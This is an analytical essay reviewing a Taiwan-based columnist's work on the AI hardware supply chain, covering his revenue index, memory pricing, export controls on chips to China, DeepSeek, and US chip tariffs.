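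The filings also give a company's total sales, and Foxconn makes iPhones as well as servers. *OEM/EMS AI servers* (Cheng, 2026) describes a split in August between "explosive" demand for AI equipment and weakening demand for assembling older consumer devices. A monthly drop in phone or laptop sales could therefore be mistaken for a drop in AI demand.

Taiwanese exporters earn mostly US dollars but report in Taiwan dollars, so a 5% rise in the local currency cuts reported sales by nearly that much even if nothing else changes. In his guide, Culpan recommends converting exporters' sales to US dollars. He quotes TSMC's growth in US dollars, but he hasn't said whether CASCI uses the same conversion.

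The missing memory makers are a real gap. Taiwan has two producers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, but they are small. TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq (2026) imply that Nanya and Winbond together took about 2% of world DRAM revenue in the first quarter. For chipmaking equipment, Culpan substitutes local builders and toolmakers, which he says follow the same trends as ASML and Tokyo Electron. These companies often book revenue when they complete a phase of a project, so their sales are uneven. He described the capacity tier as "weakening significantly" in April and as growing like nothing he had ever seen in May. He warned readers to be careful with this tier but then based the May headline on it.

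The last weakness, a short public record, will fade with time. Culpan says he kept a rudimentary version of the index for more than a decade, but it wasn't specific to AI and he used it privately. The few public readings have all been rises, so nobody can yet know whether CASCI would give useful warning of a downturn, which is what its readers would most want from it.

### Comparison with DIGITIMES and Epoch AI

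DIGITIMES runs its own monthly trackers from Taiwanese revenue data. They show how much depends on the choice of measure, though they aren't independent evidence. In the same month that Culpan reported significant weakness in server assembly, Chen (2026), in *AI server tracker*, reported triple-digit gains in the AI supply chain and a surge among server makers. Both can be right, because a company whose annual growth drops from 150% to 110% is still booming even as it slows down. Culpan was describing the change in pace, and a reader who took "weakness" to mean falling sales would have misunderstood him. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan export orders hit record*, reported that Taiwan's export orders also hit a record that May.

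Wang and Culpan agree more closely on June. Wang (2026), in *Taiwan AI server tracker*, found that makers of rails and server cases had the fastest annual growth, and Culpan saw unprecedented growth in metal parts.

Epoch AI instead measures computing capacity. It splits chip companies' quarterly revenue between types of chip and uses the chips' prices to estimate how many were sold. It then converts the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year.

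That is much faster than the 63% annual growth in Taiwanese hardware revenue in March. The two figures cover different products and periods, but a large gap makes sense because each new generation of chips does more computing for the money. Epoch's estimate is the better guide to how much AI computing the world is adding. It avoids the problems with memory prices and consignment, though it depends on guesses about chip prices. CASCI comes out sooner, since Culpan publishes it within days of the filing deadline.

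Epoch also found some evidence of a further slowdown. It wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations, much as Culpan had argued in May.

### Taiwan's other AI winners

A month before he launched the index, Culpan used the same filings in Culpium's *There's a Whole Lot of Taiwanese AI Winners Not Called TSMC*. Sales at Taiwan's nearly 1,000 listed companies had risen 27% in US dollars in the first two months of 2026, while analysts expected 8.5% growth from the large American companies in the S&P 500. Wistron, a server assembler, nearly tripled its sales from a year earlier, an increase of $10.3 billion. Foxconn's sales rose by $8.4 billion. Sales grew 64% at United Integrated Services, which builds fabs for TSMC, and rose from $133,000 to $8.9 million at Favite, a small maker of inspection equipment.

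These figures support his point that the AI boom has spread well beyond TSMC, but not his stronger claim that the rest of Taiwan is "equally irreplaceable". Fast growth shows that customers want a product, but it is weak evidence that they couldn't buy it elsewhere. Several Taiwanese assemblers compete to build similar servers, while no other company makes the most advanced chips on TSMC's scale.

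Culpan also presents the 27% as an average across the whole exchange, not the work of "a handful of blockbuster companies". But it appears to be the growth in total sales, which the largest companies would dominate, and he designed CASCI to avoid that problem. DIGITIMES reviewed 238 technology companies for the first quarter and concluded that the strong headline numbers hid a deeply divided industry.

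### Memory makers and their prices

Culpan's most effective use of public accounts is in Culpium's *Memory Makers Are Strangling the Rest of the Tech Industry*, from the end of April 2026. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue and average price both rose about 65% in the first quarter from the previous quarter, so it sold hardly any more memory. Samsung's prices rose more than 90% while its shipments grew by a few percent, and Micron's results looked similar. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook* (2026) found the same pattern in trade data for April, when the value of memory exports reached a record but volumes were largely flat on the year.

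Culpan concludes from this that the three companies failed to take the AI boom seriously and are now exploiting the shortage. He points out that in May 2023 he predicted AI companies would need huge amounts of DRAM. He was right that demand would rise, and he made the prediction when AI servers were still new to most investors. But he did not say when it would happen, and predicting demand is easier than committing billions of dollars to meet it.

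The accounts can't show companies' motives either. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects memory makers to raise output in 2026 mainly by upgrading their production processes, because new cleanrooms take time to build. Flat shipments in one quarter therefore reflect decisions made years earlier. In a related objection, readers commented under the column that memory makers have lived through repeated booms and busts, and that customers who promise to buy today may be gone when the new factory opens.

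Culpan had defended TSMC's caution on much the same grounds in January. If anything, memory makers have more reason to be careful because, as he notes, their products are commodities whose prices fall quickly in a glut. He never explains why he considers caution prudent at TSMC but complacent at SK Hynix.

His forecast looks sound so far. He expected most new investment to go into high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, and he expected phone and PC makers to suffer for years. Xiaomi's phone shipments had already fallen 19% in the first quarter. In October 2026 DIGITIMES relayed reports that Samsung wanted to charge more than three times its current price for next-generation high-bandwidth memory in 2027. Samsung also reportedly planned to buy ordinary DRAM for its televisions from Winbond. Culpan had warned that the neglected business in ordinary DRAM would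 pass to Chinese suppliers, but the Winbond report suggests that some of it may go to Taiwan.

### How long the boom lasts, and where the computing happens

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in May 2026 that AI was probably in the third inning of a nine-inning game. Culpan put it in the first inning when Ghost Island Media asked whether the boom was a bubble. Innings aren't a precise measure, but he clearly expects many more years of growth.

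Suppliers agree with him. Lee (2026), in *Wiwynn sees no AI bubble for 4 years as capex surges*, reports that the server maker's president, William Lin, found demand so strong that even rapid expansion felt too slow. This is weak evidence, because Lin sells servers and order books are usually full just before a boom ends. The buyers' finances give more cause for doubt. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money, so the boom could end because investors lose patience, even if people still want more AI.

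Culpan also told Ghost Island Media that computing would slowly move from big data centres to users' devices, changing how companies make hardware. He expects the industry to shift from training models to running them to answer requests, known as inference, and expects more inference to happen on phones and laptops. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, saw signs of this at Computex and Apple's developer conference, with companies planning to handle more of the routine, sensitive and urgent work locally.

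So far, though, growth in inference is also producing bigger data centres. TrendForce lists it as a reason cloud companies are upgrading their servers, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both trends can continue if total use grows fast enough, and Culpan did say the move would be slow.

In his memory column, Culpan expects ordinary DRAM to stay scarce and expensive for years. That could hold back on-device AI, because a phone or laptop needs plenty of memory to run a capable model. He didn't mention this obstacle in the interview. Samsung's phone business is already responding to higher costs by favouring premium phones over cheap ones. If other makers do the same, on-device AI will reach people with expensive phones first, and everyone else will keep using data centres.

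## Arguments about export controls, tariffs and China

Since his time at Bloomberg, Culpan has argued about decisions in Washington and Beijing that can redirect the supply chain he measures each month. His support for American export controls, which restrict sales of certain chips and chipmaking tools, has grown firmer. In October 2022 he allowed that new controls on China "may arguably" have merit. By December 2025 he was calling it a mistake to loosen them.

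### The Bloomberg columns

In 2022 Beijing told government agencies to replace foreign computers with Chinese brands running Chinese operating systems, which could mean replacing more than 50 million machines. The order exempted foreign processors. In *Made-in-China PC Rule Won’t Advance Nation’s Tech Prowess*, Culpan pointed out that China had no processor makers to rival Intel and AMD. He concluded that the rule would raise sales for companies such as Lenovo without advancing Chinese technology. He was right about the order as written, but by early 2024 Beijing was also steering agencies towards a list of approved Chinese processors.

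That August, TSMC's chairman and its founder met Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, in Taipei. In *TSMC Chose the US. Now It Must Handle China*, Culpan argued that the company had already sided with the US and would remain everybody's foundry, "Except China's." Washington had cut it off from Huawei, once among its largest customers, and its Chinese revenue had fallen 30% in a year. Its first Arizona fab would start with technology about a decade ahead of anything it used in China. If it took CHIPS Act money, as he expected, it could expand in China only with very old processes.

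Culpan was right about the direction, as TSMC has since committed far more money to Arizona. But his last line was too simple. Two months later he put China at 10% of TSMC's revenue, and the company still distinguishes between Chinese orders that worry Washington and those that don't.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the tools and software for making chips at 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). In *US Chip Restrictions on China*, Culpan (2022) expected little immediate effect on China because few of its chipmakers had reached that level. He objected to the timing, because chip shares were already falling and a recession seemed close. Although shareholders could reasonably dislike a rule on those grounds, they are a poor reason for a government to delay one it considers necessary for security. He also wrote only about chipmaking,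 although the same rules limited exports of AI processors, which became the more contentious part.

Huawei tested the controls in late August 2023 by releasing a phone whose processor came from SMIC, China's largest foundry. In a column the following week, republished by TechCentral, Culpan called the chip evolutionary, because SMIC had already made a simpler 7nm chip for Bitcoin mining. He explained how SMIC could make such chips with older machines. Chipmakers use light to mark out circuits on a wafer, and older machines can't draw the finest lines in one exposure. Exposing the wafer four or more times can build up a finer pattern, but it takes more machines and is slower.

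Culpan thought the rules were badly drawn because they restricted tools according to the chips those tools were supposed to make. A company could get round them by using less advanced tools repeatedly. He compared this to banning jet engines above a certain speed without noticing that a plane can carry four slower ones.

Culpan wrote that Chinese companies might reach 5nm with their old tools but were highly unlikely to get further. This fits what SMIC had achieved by late 2025, when it was making Huawei phone chips on a process that came close to 5nm, though it packed transistors less tightly than TSMC's 5nm process. But he was too quick to call the extra cost of repeated exposures "marginal", because a country that wants millions of AI processors can't absorb low output and high costs as easily as a phone maker can.

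### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI processor, to approved customers in China. Culpan opposed the decision, but he first made the strongest case for it in Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, drawing heavily on the arguments of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The case starts with the argument that Nvidia could take sales from its Chinese rivals and stunt their growth. Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba want the best chips they can get. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other local suppliers, which can spend the revenue on research and factories and gradually catch up.

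The next argument is about software. Developers build AI systems on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another is slow and costly. If China's AI industry depended on CUDA, Washington could threaten to cut off access whenever the two governments were in a dispute. Finally, if Chinese companies are going to spend billions of dollars on chips, American companies may as well receive the money.

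Culpan himself argues that the dependence wouldn't last. In 25 years of covering the region, he had never seen a foreign company establish an unassailable position in China. Local companies work to replace foreign ones, and Beijing helps push the foreign companies out once a substitute exists. Nvidia's chips could speed this up, because Nvidia sells them partly as tools for designing and making other chips. He also argues that American restrictions didn't spur China to develop its own industry. Beijing had already been spending heavily on chips for decades, so in his view cutting off better technology "can only stifle" the effort.

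This last argument doesn't answer part of the case he had just built. Beijing's ambition may well be fixed, but a ban on Nvidia still gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and revenue. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China is responding to the controls with a "whole-of-nation effort" to do without Western chip technology. That effort could be older than the controls, as Culpan says, and still have gained urgency and customers from them. He also never answers the point about American revenue.

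A better reply to the revenue argument is that Chinese chipmakers may already be selling everything they can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power a year and local suppliers can produce only 30. Nvidia could then sell them 70 units before taking any sales from Huawei and other local suppliers, and China would have more than three times as much computing power.

ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with former State Department and National Security Council official Chris McGuire, describes such a shortfall and argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. If McGuire is right, H200 sales would mostly give China computing power it couldn't otherwise get. This is why supporters of the controls say the sales would surrender an American lead. The argument weakens as Chinese output grows, so someone could reasonably oppose the sales now and favour them in a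 few years.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes a more favourable view of the controls than its sister paper, but on two conditions. Washington must prevent large-scale smuggling and stop Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. The steelman amounts to a proposal to meet the second condition by no longer keeping chips scarce. Smuggling weakens the case for controls but doesn't remove it. The more sceptical CSIS paper cites a 2024 New York Times report that vendors in Shenzhen were selling restricted chips by the hundreds or thousands. A large AI developer needs many more than that, as well as support and a dependable supply, so legal sales could still make a big difference.

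Culpan's doubts that chip sales would help Washington control China look well founded, and the best evidence is Beijing's own behaviour. In mid-2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. A government that turns down chips to avoid depending on them is unlikely to let Washington gain much leverage through CUDA. Beijing's reluctance also weakens the fear that the sales would give up the US lead, since the chips can't help China if Beijing keeps them out. How much harm the sales would do depends on how many chips Beijing lets in.

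### DeepSeek and the chip curbs

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released an AI model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had backfired. Brookings, another Washington think tank, published an article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less.

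Culpan called the argument that export curbs had inspired DeepSeek's efficiency "asinine". In Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley*, published on 3 February, he traced that efficiency to the company's parent, a quantitative hedge fund. Such funds make money by picking useful signals out of a mass of data, and their computing costs come straight out of profit. He noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, credited a young researcher with the idea for an important technique that reduces the memory a model needs. Culpan also argued that if the curbs had inspired such work, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have done it first. Liang had said that money was never his problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was.

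Liang's remark is good evidence that the curbs hurt, but it fits poorly with the headline's claim that they were "less relevant than people think". The comparison with the big internet companies is weaker evidence. Companies under the same pressure can respond differently, and Culpan describes those four as bloated and hierarchical. The shortage could have pushed DeepSeek to be efficient because its culture allowed it to react.

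There is also direct evidence that the curbs shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, DeepSeek got competitive performance partly by making better use of the bandwidth between those chips. Engineers with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do this.

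Culpan was right to reject DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as proof that export controls had backfired, though the timing of the controls supports this view better than his argument about culture does. ChinaTalk points out that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, and that the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. DeepSeek's success therefore showed little about what tight controls would do over several years, and it couldn't prove that the controls worked either.

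Culpan's description of DeepSeek as having "borrowed" from other developers' models also fits an assessment made a year later by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Rasser told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek was an impressive "fast follower", suited to cheap, standardised uses of AI.

Culpan's claim that censorship was DeepSeek's "unsolvable weakness" looks less well supported. He argued that a model can't reach general intelligence if its makers remove parts of history from its data. A reader replied that Chinese open models, when run on a private server, had answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. One reader's test proves little, but it suggests that at least some of the censorship comes from a filter added after training, which a user can avoid.

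### The Bitdeer report

Two weeks before the DeepSeek column, Culpan wrote about a different weakness in the controls. His Culpium exclusive *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* (17 January 2025) reported that TSMC would start making Bitcoin-mining chips for Bitdeer in Arizona that quarter. Bitdeer is registered in Singapore, but it began as a division of the Chinese mining company Bitmain, and Bitmain founder Wu Jihan runs it.

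The connection mattered because of a third company, Sophgo, for which TSMC had made chips that turned out to be for Huawei. In the week of Culpan's report, the US put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts American technology exports to named companies. Chiang Min-yen of DSET, a research institute in Taipei, had traced links between Sophgo, Huawei and Bitmain. Chiang told Culpan that Bitdeer's ties to Bitmain raised "significant red flags", though it was unclear whether Bitdeer had broken any rules.

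Culpan thought the Arizona work was legal but unwise. Bitdeer had no clear link to Huawei, and Wu had left Bitmain partly because he didn't want to move into AI. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company could distinguish an AI chip from a mining chip. Culpan believed him, but wondered why TSMC would take the risk for such a customer after the Sophgo affair. TSMC told Culpan that it complied with export controls, but neither confirmed nor denied the plan.

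Bitdeer's accounts confirm that it was a serious TSMC customer. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Targets 40 EH/s in 2025, Pays $240M to TSMC for SEALMINER* (2025) reports that the company's prepayments rose from $97 million to $310 million during 2024, which Bitdeer attributed to advances to TSMC for a new mining chip. But that chip seems to have come from Taiwan. On its *BTDR Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Bitdeer blamed a delay of about a month on an earthquake there on 21 January. TSMC could still have made some of Bitdeer's chips in Arizona, as Culpan reported, but his sources are the only evidence for it.

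His warning is harder to judge. Mining chips are no use for AI, so the danger lay in who was buying them and what else they might later order. Taking that kind of risk can be unwise even if a company does it for years without consequences.

### Who would pay a tax on Taiwanese chips

In early 2025 Trump threatened to tax Taiwanese chips at up to 100%. Culpium's *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US* argued on 6 February that American companies would end up paying the tax. TSMC was short of capacity for packaging AI chips and its customers had no other supplier, so it had little reason to cut its prices to offset a tax.

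A tariff's effect would depend on which products the government taxed. Using American trade data, Culpan found that the US imported about $56 billion of chips and related hardware from Taiwan in 2024. Only $10 billion was stand-alone chips. Another $22.6 billion was in a category that included graphics processors and modules, and $23.6 billion was fully or partly assembled systems. The distinction matters for AI because Nvidia usually sells its best processors already mounted on a board.

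A tax on stand-alone chips would miss most of that trade and hit Intel and AMD instead, because both import processors that TSMC makes for them. If Intel passed on a 100% tax in full, a $256 chip would cost $512. The tax would also penalise companies that import parts to assemble servers in the US. Foxconn was expanding in Texas, and Culpan expected some server assembly to move to Mexico or Vietnam, or back to Taiwan, if the parts became too expensive. A broader tax would raise costs for Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that Trump had promoted on his first full day in office.

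Culpan suspected that Trump really wanted TSMC to promise more investment in the US, which it did the following month. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Special Commentary* says the promise appears to have softened Trump's language about Taiwan and delayed the tariffs. Culpan had half-jokingly advised Wei to keep any pledge vague and not worry about delivering it. TSMC took its pledge more seriously, and in December 2026 Trump joined a ground-breaking for its Arizona expansion, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026).

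The chip tariff Trump eventually imposed in January 2026 was much milder than the one he had threatened. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, describes a 25% duty on a narrow band of advanced chips, with an exemption for anything imported for American data centres. In the first half of 2026 the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, and importers paid the duty on hardly any of them. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reports a separate 10% tariff in July on certain Taiwanese goods.

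The exemption supports Culpan's argument, because it protects the buyers he said a tax would hurt. But it also leaves his prediction of a "disaster" untested as yet. A 25% duty on those $143.2 billion of imports would have been about $36 billion in six months, but the cloud companies are spending so much on AI that they might have paid it and carried on.

The exemption may not last. Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) reports that the government was due to review it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, still wants a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to American manufacturing. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that extending tariffs to data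 centres would cost about $180 billion a year. CCIA is a technology industry lobby with an interest in a high estimate, but it agrees with Culpan about who would pay.

### Did Taiwan steal the American chip industry?

In a 2026 Fox News interview, Trump also defended tariffs by claiming that Taiwan "stole our chip industry" and that chipmakers would never have left the US if earlier presidents had taxed imports, according to Moneywise's *Trump says Taiwan 'stole our chip industry'*. Culpan replied in Culpium with *Dear President Trump, We Didn't Steal Your Chip Business*, a satirical letter in the voice of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, that makes a serious historical argument.

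According to the letter, a Taiwanese research institute paid the American company RCA $3.5 million in 1976 to teach its engineers to make chips. Around the same time, Morris Chang, then at Texas Instruments, proposed making chips for other companies, but his bosses weren't interested. Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan a decade later, after Intel and Texas Instruments both declined to invest. TSMC then gave American designers such as Qualcomm and Nvidia a manufacturer that didn't compete with them. The letter concludes that Taiwan, if anything, saved the American chip industry.

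Culpan is right about theft. A company that sells its knowledge under contract hasn't been robbed, and neither has one that turns down a business plan. But he doesn't answer Trump's other claim, that tariffs would have kept factories in the US. Tariffs might have kept some, but they would have made chips more expensive for the American companies that were learning to compete on design. "Saved" also describes only part of the industry. TSMC helped Nvidia and Qualcomm grow without factories, which also made it easier for other American companies to give theirs up.

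His most specific example is AMD, which sold its factories to investors from the United Arab Emirates. They named the business GlobalFoundries and required AMD to keep using it. After AMD could move its best chips to TSMC in 2019, the letter says, its revenue doubled within two years and "climbed four-times" within four.

The first figure is right and the second is too high. AMD's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in 2019 to $16.4 billion in 2021, about 2.4 times as much. It reached $23.6 billion in 2022 and slipped to $22.7 billion in 2023, or 3.4 times the 2019 figure. TSMC clearly helped, but it wasn't responsible for all of the growth. Some came from Xilinx, a chip designer AMD bought in early 2022. AMD had also introduced a much better processor design in 2017, when GlobalFoundries still made AMD's chips.

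The letter also implies that AMD had to sell its factories because it was losing too much money to keep up. In 2024 Culpan had argued that the sale hurt AMD's shareholders. Both could be true if AMD needed to sell but accepted bad terms.

### Why American fabs would not be enough

Culpan argued in late 2022, after Congress had passed the CHIPS Act, that the US would still depend on Taiwan even if it won back a large share of chipmaking. *US Focus on Chips Could Prove to Be a Fatal Flaw* points out that American-made wafers would still need packaging, mostly in Asia. Devices also need connectors, cables, screens and antennas, and the vast majority of the companies that make them are outside the US. Moving all of TSMC to America would therefore not make the country independent.

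This policy argument has held up better than his others, but assembly has moved further than he expected. He cited Foxconn's failed plans in Wisconsin as a sign of how hard it was to make devices in the US. Foxconn now makes more AI servers in the US than in any other country. A server rack costs so much that American wages add relatively little to its price. His doubts about making iPhones in the US still look reasonable.

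In December 2022 President Biden visited TSMC's Arizona site and said it could be a "game changer". Culpan disagreed in another column carried by TechCentral. He calculated that two Arizona fabs would provide 2.85% of TSMC's output in 2026, which was slightly too high because the second has yet to open. He estimated that meeting all American demand from local fabs would cost TSMC around $1 trillion. Including the July 2026 pledge, TSMC has promised $265 billion, about a quarter of that.

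Culpan worried more about knowledge than production volume. TSMC does its research, development and planning in Taiwan, so a Chinese attack would cut its Arizona fabs off from the people who improve their processes and solve their problems. He thought the American fabs would soon be "at the mercy" of the war. They would certainly fall behind, but experienced staff could probably keep making existing designs for a while if they could still get materials and packaging. Even a few months of supply could be valuable in a war, and Culpan partly conceded this, writing that it was "somewhat true" that a little local production is better than none.

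Anyone who depends on Taiwan also depends on its electricity. Industry uses about 55.7% of the island's power, according to Yeh-Tang Huang, a guest on the energy podcast Volts. Data centres use under 1%, according to The Reporter's *Taiwan's Data Centers Still Use Less Than 1% of the Island's Electricity* (2026), so for AI the larger risk is to the factories that make the hardware. The Reporter finds the strain in regional grids and substations rather than the island's total supply. TrendForce likewise puts data centres' applications for power through 2035 at 1.1 to 1.2 gigawatts, well within the 2 to 3 gigawatts planners have available for them.

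A shortage of power could therefore delay a new factory in a crowded area without limiting Taiwan's overall output. Dependence on gas is a more serious weakness, because Taiwan imports nearly all of it by sea. Gas now generates about half of Taiwan's electricity, up from 40% not long ago, and Huang expects about 80 new gas plants between 2026 and 2034. The new plants will help Taiwan meet demand in peacetime but leave its chip factories more exposed to a Chinese blockade.
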